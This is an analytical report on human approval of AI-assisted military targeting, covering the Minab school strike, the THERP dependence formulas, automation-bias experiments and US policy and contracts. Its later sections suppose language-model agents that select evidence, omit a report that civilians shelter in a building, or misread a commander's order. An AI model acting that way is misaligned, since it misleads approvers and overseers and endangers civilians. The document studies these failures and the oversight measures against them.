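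CSIS, which quotes Cukor's estimate, concludes that MSS can speed up decisions without a loss of rigor. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect similar software for planning air missions to free people for work that needs human judgment. There is also a little evidence on quality. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, in a simulated fight, AI cut decisions that might have taken five hours to one hour and made them more accurate. A fall in T should therefore not count as evidence of careless review.

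But the time saved goes to judgment only if the organization keeps enough staff to use it that way. If Cukor's 3 percent applied to the targeting cell of 2003, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. The cell that matched its output had 20 people, so even if they spent no time gathering data, they had a third of the analysis time for the same work. The 3 percent is an offhand estimate about the old way of working in general, and the true share in that cell could have been lower. At 1 percent, the two cells would have had equal analysis time. Still, the calculation shows that staff cuts can cancel out a large saving in gathering time.

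The time saved also goes mainly to analysts, since a commander who receives a finished target folder never spent 97 percent of the time collecting its contents. Faster gathering gives the commander more folders, and perhaps better ones. The commander then has less time for each folder, unless some of the people who used to gather data become reviewers.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favor wider use of such software, but its risks, they write, include pressure to reduce the time and people for complex judgments. They also worry that staff will check less themselves because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House has warned of the same habit, according to the Arms Control Association. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as reported in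 Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. These warnings are reasonable, but like Cukor's estimate, they don't include measured review times.

### Records that would decide between the two

Manson told Hendrix that judging whether people vet decisions adequately would require the military to share how long it takes over each one and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Much of this may already exist, since people told Manson that the system tags every piece of data and that staff can trace it afterwards. The most useful records would be these:

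- when each item appeared on the approver's screen, and when the approver decided
- which images and reports the approver opened in between
- how many other items were waiting at that moment
- whether the approver accepted the item, rejected it or sent it back
- how many people were on duty with the authority to approve

One could compare similar targets using records from before and after a unit adopted the software. If Cukor is right, T will have fallen while approvers and analysts spent at least as long examining each target and opened at least as many sources. If the critics are right, examination time will have fallen along with T.

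Records from before MSS may be poor because people did so much of the work by hand. In that case, comparing quiet and busy hours within one unit would be a better test. If officers spend four minutes reviewing a vehicle in a quiet hour and 20 seconds on a similar vehicle when 50 items are waiting, the workload is determining the review time. Busy hours might also bring easier targets, such as a column of tanks on an open road, so the comparison has to match targets by type and by distance from civilians.

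The average alone would be misleading, because a few long reviews can raise it even when hundreds of others are very short. The median and the fastest tenth are more informative. Screen time may overstate the review if an officer leaves a folder open during a phone call. It may understate the review if the officer studied the target in a briefing that morning and needs only a few seconds to confirm it.

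Each approval in the count should have its measured time next to it, for example "A = 3: analyst 6 minutes, duty officer 40 seconds, aircrew unknown". If the times come from the formula instead, the record should label them as estimates and include the numbers of reviewers, hours and items used to calculate them.

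## When several approvals are worth less than their number

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Several groups are supposed to check a target like this before anyone fires, but in Minab they seem to have relied on the same outdated record, so more review time would have helped only if they had used it to check other evidence.

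### The record behind the target

The school building used to be part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues report in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that the nearby watchtowers disappeared and the school got three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

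The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labeled the building a military target when it passed its data to US Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. This account comes from people briefed on the preliminary findings of a military investigation.

One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The Minab record may not have been unusual, since some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

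The target-development software also displayed alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The sources believed that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026).

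An alert of this kind adds nothing to A, because the target still moves forward when people ignore the alert. The software could instead have held back every target with expired intelligence until an analyst renewed the intelligence, so that skipping the check would have stopped the strike.

### Several checks and one source

No public account lists everyone who approved the target. Doctrine suggests four approvals for a planned cruise missile strike, from vetting to the air component commander's decision. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes further checks that former military officials would expect, including scrutiny by lawyers and a review 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The table lists both the approvals and the further checks.

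| Check | What it probably started from | What could have revealed the school |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting, if it took place | The DIA record | Recent images, or the 2019 note |
| Validation and legal scrutiny | The target record | A corrected record |
| Review 24 to 48 hours before | The target record | Old and new images side by side |
| Approval by the commanders | A list or plan built from the records | The warnings that the intelligence was old |
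| Launch | Coordinates | Nothing the crew could see |

The validation team can compare a target with the no-strike list, the lawyers can apply the law of war, and the commanders can weigh the military value, all without a mistake. If the record describes the school as a naval facility, they will all still approve the strike. Albergotti writes that reviewers who didn't compare current photos with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

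The vetting row also affects earlier counts. The doctrinal baseline treated vetting as a blocking approval, but the Los Angeles Times describes it as optional. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, yet it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. If a commander may skip vetting, the path with the fewest approvals leaves it out, and every count for a deliberate strike that includes vetting falls by one. The count for a strike by a piloted aircraft would fall from five to four.

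The US military had made a similar mistake before. In 1999 the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Barnes and colleagues write that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and they ordered the strike, which killed three people.

### Humans, software or both

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists, not AI. Officials similarly told Barnes and colleagues in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the error, since an internet search would have turned up the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

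Later reporting attributes a larger role to software. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that MSS recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Citing the same investigation, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds that some staff expected the software to flag stale intelligence. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline goes further than Bloomberg's findings, which also cite old imagery and staff cuts.

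The two accounts are compatible. People left the record out of date, software added it to a list, and other people assumed it was sound because it was listed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it did not create the faulty intelligence.

The staff who expected a flag seem to have counted the software as a check. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It later added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This could make approvals less dependent on the old record if the feature uses current images, but it would help much less if the feature searches only the same database.

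None of these accounts shows that a language model wrote the nomination. A model asked to draft one from the DIA record would probably have written "naval facility" too. Albergotti's internet search would have helped only if someone had connected the model to the internet and asked it to look for signs that the target was civilian.

Central Command had a team whose job was to reduce harm to civilians, but cuts had shrunk it from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. It is unclear from the reports whether the team could have refused a target. Even without that power, the team might have been the group most likely to find the school, because its members would have been asking who used the building while others were confirming that the building belonged to the base.

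The investigation's findings could settle how many people approved the target and what each of them saw. Cohen writes that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but that Central Command held on to it. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review, and blamed the delay on failures that went back years. The report was still unpublished on October 23, and Bloomberg's sources said senior Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections.

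### From a count to an effective count

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how much a second check helps when the same conditions mislead both checkers. Their standard method is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If N is the probability that one person working alone misses an error, THERP has five formulas for the probability that the next person also misses it when the first has.

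The table applies them to three approvals with N = 0.1. P is the probability that all three approvers miss the error.

| Dependence | Next approver misses with probability | For N = 0.1 | P | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.002 | 2.7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.005 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

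The formula for high dependence is equivalent to assuming that the second approver has a 1 in 2 chance of copying the first one's verdict, and so repeating the mistake. Otherwise, the second approver examines the target afresh and misses the error with probability N. The overall probability of missing the error is the average of 1 and N, which is (1 + N)/2. The chance of copying is 1 in 7 at moderate dependence and 1 in 20 at low dependence.

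The effective count, in the last column, is the number of fully independent approvals that would catch errors as well as the actual ones do. It isn't part of THERP, but it follows from the same probabilities. With k independent approvals, an error gets through with probability N multiplied by itself k times. Setting this equal to P and solving for k gives:

effective count = log(P) ÷ log(N)

At high dependence and N = 0.1, each approver after the first adds only 0.26 to the effective count. Five approvals are therefore worth about two independent ones, and the seven that follow a false claim in a model's summary are worth about 2.6. If a commander has three highly dependent approvals, adding a fourth of the same kind would raise the effective count from 1.5 to about 1.8, while adding a fully independent approver would raise it to 2.5.

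Dependence can also change which path needs fixing. In the hypothetical unit with a routine path of five approvals and an urgent path of two, independent approvers let through about 51 of every 100,000 wrong nominations, nearly all on the urgent path. With high dependence, the total rises to about 1,140, and only 24 percent of those take the urgent path, because five approvals no longer protect much better than two. Adding a third, equally dependent approver to the urgent path would prevent about 11 percent of the wrong strikes, compared with almost 90 percent if all the approvers were independent.

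Swain and Guttmann wrote for nuclear plants, and an analyst judges the level of dependence from factors such as how close together the two people work and how similar their tasks are. An effective count of 1.5 is therefore a rough estimate, and it helps to calculate the count for the levels on either side as well.

### When no approver has the evidence

The formulas assume that the first approver has a fair chance of catching the error. In Minab, someone who saw only the old record had almost no chance. If N is close to 1 for a particular mistake, even an effective count of one, which treats the approvals as completely dependent, is too high.

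The solution is to keep N fixed at the miss rate of a reviewer with adequate evidence and to set P to the actual approvers' combined miss rate. Suppose that a reviewer with current images misses a school 10 percent of the time, but four approvers with the old record all miss it 95 percent of the time. The effective count is log(0.95) ÷ log(0.1), or about 0.02. A would be four, since all four people were shown the claim "naval facility" and could have refused it.

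The summary that omits the clinic in the customs house is a milder case. Six of the seven approvers have no reason to doubt the summary, and the seventh is the analyst who has the source documents. If the analyst reads those documents carefully, the seven approvals are worth about one. Otherwise they are worth close to zero.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Approvers can defer to software even when they have good evidence of their own. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this in two experiments with 558 volunteers, using a simulated drone task. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images labeled as showing enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its label. They decided whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, and could change their answer before deciding whether to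 fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decisions in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first answers to about 50 percent on their final answers, no better than chance.

The participants had committed to an answer before they heard the advice, which many people would consider a good safeguard. But the task was hard by design, and nobody could look at the marked image again. An officer who can reopen the imagery should be harder to sway, so the result applies best to approvers who have only the software's advice and a fading memory of the image.

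Suppose each of three approvers would notice an error 90 percent of the time but defers to the software in 60 percent of those cases. Each then misses the error with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Even if the three never influence each other, the error passes all of them 26 percent of the time. A single reviewer who never deferred to the software would miss it only 10 percent of the time, so by that standard the three approvers have an effective count of about 0.6.

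*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make approvers more trusting. The adviser's perceived competence also mattered, so a confident briefing from a vendor could well raise N.

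Unlike the two experiments above, a medical trial used language-model text, which comes with reasons that sound plausible. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73 percent, against about 85 percent for the doctors who got sound advice. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

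The drop was smaller than in the drone task, probably because the doctors had the full case notes and years of training. This fits the idea that people with their own evidence are better at resisting bad advice, though other differences between the tasks could also explain the smaller drop.

All three studies measure how far one person depends on a machine. None had a second person approve the first one's decision, so they can't show which THERP level suits a chain of approvals. An experiment in which three officers reviewed the same language-model nomination in sequence, with varying access to the sources, would be more useful than another test of a single operator.

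### Davidovic's case that judgment disappears first

Davidovic argues that an approval may contain little human judgment even if engineers keep it outside the language-model agent. The argument concerns agents that combine sensor data and reports into a picture of the battlefield, and it starts from two things these agents take over from people.

An agent can take the initiative in choosing sensors and deciding when to consult a person. For example, it may remember that tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent color in an earlier case, and accept a lower level of confidence this time. It can also interpret what conflicting reports mean and what the commander's order requires. Even if engineers write a rule for when the agent must ask a human, a language model may be interpreting that rule.

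Davidovic then proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgment must be part of the explanation for why this target was struck rather than another. It isn't enough that a person could have physically prevented the strike. In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. The officer's omission explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor made the decision and signed the papers.

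Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that the agent's changing sub-goals and memory put the outcome too far from anything the designers intended. The second is that people could monitor the agent, to which Davidovic replies that no human can follow so many decisions in real time, so the monitor would have to be another AI. The third is that a human still makes the final decision. Here Davidovic returns to the prosecutor example and argues that where agents have displaced human judgment in this way, insisting on a final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing".

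The Minab strike fits the analogy closely, because the old record explains it better than any approver's signature does. But no one has reported that a language-model agent chose that evidence, and the embassy bombing happened in 1999, before such agents existed. Human organizations can also give approvers a misleading selection of evidence. Agents might make the problem more widespread, since one agent could select the evidence for every target on a list, and harder to investigate, since there may be no analyst to ask why something is missing.

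The argument against counting approvals holds when everything an approver sees has passed through the agent. Suppose an agent describes a warehouse as a weapons store and leaves out a report that families shelter there. Five officers read the description and approve. If the omission leaves no trace, A is zero under the counting rules, which fits Davidovic's view. But if the agent wrote "no civilians present", all five officers see that claim and A is five, although they have no more evidence than in the first case, so the effective count is needed to correct A.

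Separate evidence changes the result. In a real case, a defense lawyer would probably find the video, because the suspect has a strong reason to mention it. In the warehouse example, if a sixth person looks at current drone video that the agent did not select, and misses the families 10 percent of the time, the effective count rises from about zero to one. That person's judgment also meets Davidovic's standard, because the strike now depends on what a human saw.

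This also weakens the reply about monitoring, because checking a conclusion against the world can be much easier than checking how the agent reached it. For example, a person can find out that a warehouse has washing hanging outside it without following thousands of intermediate steps.

The extra work seems manageable if only targets about to be struck get the additional check. At five minutes each, checking the average of about 370 strikes a day in Iran would take 31 hours, or four people working eight-hour shifts. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about ten people, as many as Central Command's civilian-harm team had before the cuts, and most of those targets could have been checked days earlier. Checking all 5,000 targets that MSS can supposedly process in a day would take about 52 people.

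A separate look at the target doesn't always answer Davidovic's objection. Current video can't confirm who someone is, as with the people Lavender marked. It also doesn't show that the agent left a better target off the list, or that it read "reduce the threat to the port" as permission to attack fishing boats. An approver who confirms that a boat is real and in the right place will still miss that misreading unless the original order is also on the screen. If the agent controls the drone and chooses when to film, the video isn't really separate from the agent.

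Davidovic accepts that human involvement can reduce the risk from faulty object recognition in target identification. The paper also recommends that the control software have some parts that no language model interprets. One such part would be a fixed rule that blocks any strike until someone has opened an image from outside the agent's selection.

### Signs that approvals depend on each other

An outsider can rarely measure dependence directly, but some of its causes and symptoms are visible.

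| Sign | How to look for it | When it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Shared source | Trace each approver's reason back to the first record or sensor | Someone has recently checked that source against another |
| Shared screen | Ask what approvers can open that isn't on it | They open different images and reports from the same screen |
| Near-zero refusal rate | Compare refusals with the errors people found later | The items were nearly all correct |
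| Only the model's wording | Ask whether approvers can see the original reports | They already know the site or the person well |

A shared source is easy to overlook, because copies of one record can look like agreement. If an assessment, a target folder and a map label all come from the same database entry, an approver may believe that three sources confirm the target. Checking the date of the underlying evidence helps, because three documents from 2026 that all rest on an image from 2013 contain no new information about the target.

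A low refusal rate has to be compared with the rate expected from an independent approver. Suppose a model writes 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong, and the first approver catches 45. The second approver sees the other five and refuses none. An independent approver who misses 10 percent of wrong nominations would miss all five only once in 100,000 tries. If the second approver's decisions depended heavily on the first's, this would happen about once in 20, so the second approver has probably been copying the first nearly every time. But if only 1 in 1,000 nominations had been wrong, the second approver would usually have had nothing to refuse, and a perfect record of agreement would be no cause for suspicion.

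Units can estimate the level of dependence by planting known errors in training. If the first approver misses 20 of 200 planted errors, N is about 0.1. The second approver then reviews those 20 mixed with many correct items. Missing 2 of the 20 suggests independence, and missing 11 suggests high dependence. The test is worth running twice, once with the first approver's signature visible and once with it hidden. If the second approver does much better when the signature is hidden, units could hide it in real operations with no drawback.

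Without such a test, the number of separate sources behind the approvals is a quick estimate of the effective count. If three of five approvers rely on the target folder and two on fresh imagery, and approvers who share a source tend to make the same mistakes, the effective count is about two. The record would then read "A = 5, two sources, effective count about 2 (estimate)". This estimate holds only for mistakes that both sources could reveal. For a mistake that only the imagery would show, such as missing a new fence around a school, the effective count is about one.

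## Checking a count against records, rules and contracts

A count based on doctrine is an estimate until someone compares it with what a unit does. A reviewer inside the armed forces can check it against the unit's records. An outsider has to use published documents and will often end up with a range. Laws, Pentagon policy and company contracts could also set a minimum number of approvals, so it helps to check how many human decision points they require, if any.

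### Records a reviewer should ask for

| Record | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System logs with names and times | Who approved an item, and how long after it appeared | An automation may act under an officer's name |
| Refusals by each approver | Whether a refusal stops the item | An approver who never refuses may have seen no bad items |
| Delegation orders | Whether one person can hold two roles on a path | Commanders may delegate by word of mouth |
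| Software permissions | Which accounts can approve, and what happens by default | Someone may have changed the settings since the strike |
| A test item | Whether the item stops when an approver stays silent | Staff who know about the test may be more careful |

The records are most useful in combination. Suppose a delegation order names three officers who may approve urgent strikes, but 12 accounts have the software permission to do so. The other nine accounts don't create a permitted path, but the count should note them. If a log shows 40 approvals under one name in the same second, the officer either approved them as a batch or had a program do it.

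One refusal that stopped an item proves that the approver can refuse. If there are five thousand approvals and no refusals, the approver may still be able to refuse, so the reviewer needs to test whether a refusal would stop an item.

For the test, the reviewer puts a made-up nomination into a training copy of the system and follows it to the point where a weapon would be released. In the first run everyone approves, which gives H and T. In each later run a different approver stays silent, so a path with five listed approvers needs five such runs. If the nomination still moves on in two of them, A seems to be three.

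The count could still be four. If either of two officers may sign, the nomination moves on when one is silent and stops only when both are. Together they provide one blocking approval, which the reviewer can find only by running the test with both silent. The reviewer should then repeat the test on the urgent path, with a deputy on duty and with the radio link cut.

### What an outsider can use

Doctrine lists the steps a strike should go through, but doesn't show which ones a unit skipped. Official demonstrations show what one user can do on a screen, but not whose permission that user needs. Investigations get closest to the facts of a real strike, though they usually come late and cover strikes that went wrong. Reporting on Minab, for example, revealed that vetting may be optional.

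Budget papers can show which programs the Pentagon plans to connect. CSIS reports that the 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, another battle management platform. More money for both may mean new links between them, which is a reason to look for new paths, but it doesn't show who approves anything.

Sworn statements are stronger evidence, but they may not cover human decision points. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, declared under oath that AI helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war in Iran. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirms that the declaration is authentic. If the first 24 hours accounted for 1,000 of those targets, the next three days averaged about 333 a day, close to the average of 370 over the first 30 days. The public figures are therefore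 reasonably consistent, but none gives the number of people who approved each target.

Official test results may become scarcer. The Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, according to the Brennan Center.

When the evidence leaves an approval in doubt, the outsider should count it in the high end of the range but not the low end. Doctrine suggests four approvals for a planned cruise missile strike on a misidentified target. But vetting may not have taken place, and the joint force commander may have delegated approval of the target list to the officer who also approves the attack plan. Each of these, if true, would lower A by one, so the range is two to four. Alongside the range, the outsider can name the documents that would narrow it, in this case the vetting record and the delegation order.

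An outsider should give a range to reflect facts they don't know, not to cover the difference between a unit's routine and urgent paths. Anyone who needs a single number should use the low end of the range, because counting an approval that doesn't exist is more dangerous than overlooking one that does.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated.

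| Requirement | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Senior officials approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding | None, because these are standing approvals |
| An operator selects the target or group for a semi-autonomous weapon | Adds one to A only if the operator selects after seeing the model's output |
| Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off | A veto window at most |
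| A weapon that can't finish the attack within the intended time and area must stop or get more input from an operator | A blocking approval, but only for attacks that exceed those limits |

The senior review requires six signatures from four officials, because two sign at both stages. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment.

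The standard is deliberately vague. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This flexibility makes sense for a ship under attack by many missiles at once, which may have seconds to respond and could be sunk if someone had to approve every interception. But the same wording covers attacks on vehicles in a town. The Brennan Center thinks broader human input into where and how to use a weapon may satisfy the standard. Such input is a standing approval, so a weapon could comply with an A of zero.

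Defense One's statement that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets is therefore accurate only for semi-autonomous weapons. Even for those weapons, A is zero if an officer selects the target, a language model then writes the coordinates for the drone, and nobody checks them.

Target groups raise a similar problem. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may still hunt them one by one. If it may, A is zero for a mistake about any single vehicle.

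The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so most summaries, draft plans and target nominations seem to fall outside it, even when they lead to a strike.

### The 2026 rewrite and the defense bill

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether that was enough time to analyze the risks, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). No revised directive is publicly known as of early December 2026. The Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it, so a reviewer with access should check.

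In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for military AI into its draft of the 2027 defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fallback to manual control.

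Those features amount to a veto window, so the Senate draft doesn't clearly require an A above zero. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the provision would stop the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in the kill chain. The provision would at least prevent the Pentagon from dropping the standard when it rewrites the directive, though officials could still decide what "appropriate" means. The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons, since it would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate one.

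The draft would be more useful to people who check counts because it would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful evidence because they show which approver caught the mistake.

The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about force. The guidelines would cover planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would bring most of the roles that the current directive doesn't cover under some kind of policy. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called it a "big change" because a conventional staff has many planners who check each other, while nobody can easily see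 how an AI system reached its plan. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, complained that the House bill did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

Several senators proposed separate bills:

- Adam Schiff's would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, Gizmodo reports. If that means a yes before each attack, the minimum A is one. If it means a power to override, the minimum is zero.
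- Kirsten Gillibrand's would bar most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. It would also send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review, which would not catch mistakes the software makes with confidence.
- Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that AI systems used to apply force make no more errors than trained operators. This addresses the model's reliability, which the count leaves out.

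Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that none of the Senate bills states how much time, information or independence an approver needs. A letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That would set a minimum A of one and make review time part of the rule, though "enough" would still have to be defined as a number.

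These were proposals. The defense bill was unfinished on October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include such limits, and they were still working on it in early December. The defense act for 2026, which is already law, has a section on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09 (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). A waiver does not change A, because the senior review never added to it, but lawmakers can use waivers to identify weapons that deserve a closer look.

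### Anthropic's limit and the Pentagon's response

A company can also try to set a minimum count through its contract. CSIS reports that the Pentagon had accepted terms restricting the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When they renegotiated Anthropic's July 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop those terms and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Brennan Center instead describes the limits as a promise Anthropic asked for after the military reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS's version seems better supported, because the Arms Control Association also writes that the Pentagon wanted to remove existing safeguards.

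The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which obliges vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. Trump's order to stop using Claude applied to all federal agencies. Anthropic challenged the label in court, partly on due process and First Amendment grounds, and had mixed results by the time of the CSIS explainer.

The government's reasoning, set out in the White House memorandum, is that commanders and agency heads are accountable for how they use AI, and that companies must not be able to block or disable systems that troops depend on. The concern is serious because a supplier that cut off a targeting tool during a battle could endanger the people using it. But a contract term that forbids one kind of weapon doesn't by itself enable the supplier to block or disable the system.

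One reason for a limit is that the models make mistakes. The Brennan Center warns that they produce false analysis that sounds persuasive, which makes commanders more likely to accept it. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, so a contract is one of the few places where anyone could have set a firm limit.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's term would have set a minimum A of one. The term concerned weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input, but an order given before the model writes anything is also human input. In its bid for the drone swarm contest, Anthropic promised only that a person could monitor the system and stop it. The term also didn't cover a summary or a nomination that people later act on.

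The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Observers largely regard this as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

### The other suppliers and the models in MSS

CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but it doesn't give the agreements' terms on human control. The Pentagon's general policy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use". If the three agreements follow that policy, human control depends on the law and on Pentagon policy. A clause guaranteeing human control "where policy requires it" would add little, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require an approval for each target.

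To set a minimum, a contract would need wording such as "No weapon may strike a target that the model proposed until a person has seen that target and approved it," which would require a blocking approval. For a model that writes drone commands, the clause would also have to cover the target in the command.

Public accounts conflict about which models MSS used in the war. CSIS names only Claude, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". But Just Security reports that Stanley swore, in the declaration about the 2,000 targets, that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in MSS. Grok may have had a minor part or worked through a separate tool. The Pentagon submitted the declaration in a lawsuit against xAI and may have wanted to stress how much it relied on the company.

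The six months that Trump gave agencies to stop using Claude have passed, but a court ruling or an exception could have kept it in use longer. CSIS could not identify a replacement. A count dated December 2026 should therefore list the current model as unconfirmed.

### Supporting or controlling the kill chain

Retired commanders set a different limit from the contracts. David Deptula, the main attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favors using AI to help select targets because analysts used to leave much of the collected information unread. Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of Army Futures Command, said adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically when a sensor detects movement.

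The distinction works for Coffman's example, where A is zero and no person judges the target. It works less well inside a system like MSS, where most people would call both summarizing and querying a database "support", even though a summary with a false claim may go through seven approvers and a faulty query through none. Telling the two uses apart requires knowing who could still have noticed the mistake.

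Oliverio reports that the witnesses who doubted human approval at the congressional hearing on September 16, 2026 also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. If they are right, a law requiring one approval per target would not fully solve the problem, because the approver might have only seconds to decide.

### When to count again

A count can go out of date without anyone touching the weapon. Four kinds of change call for a new one:

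- a new link between programs, such as one that sends summaries straight to a tool that offers commanders targets
- delegated authority that gives one person two roles on a path
- a default switched from "no" to "yes" when an approver doesn't answer
- a model in a new role, such as sending a drone its orders instead of recommending the drone to an officer

The count depends on procedures as much as engineering. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack, according to Just Security. If a language model assigned such a drone to a target, the operator's decision would add one to A. A commander could remove that decision by changing the procedure, without changing the drone.

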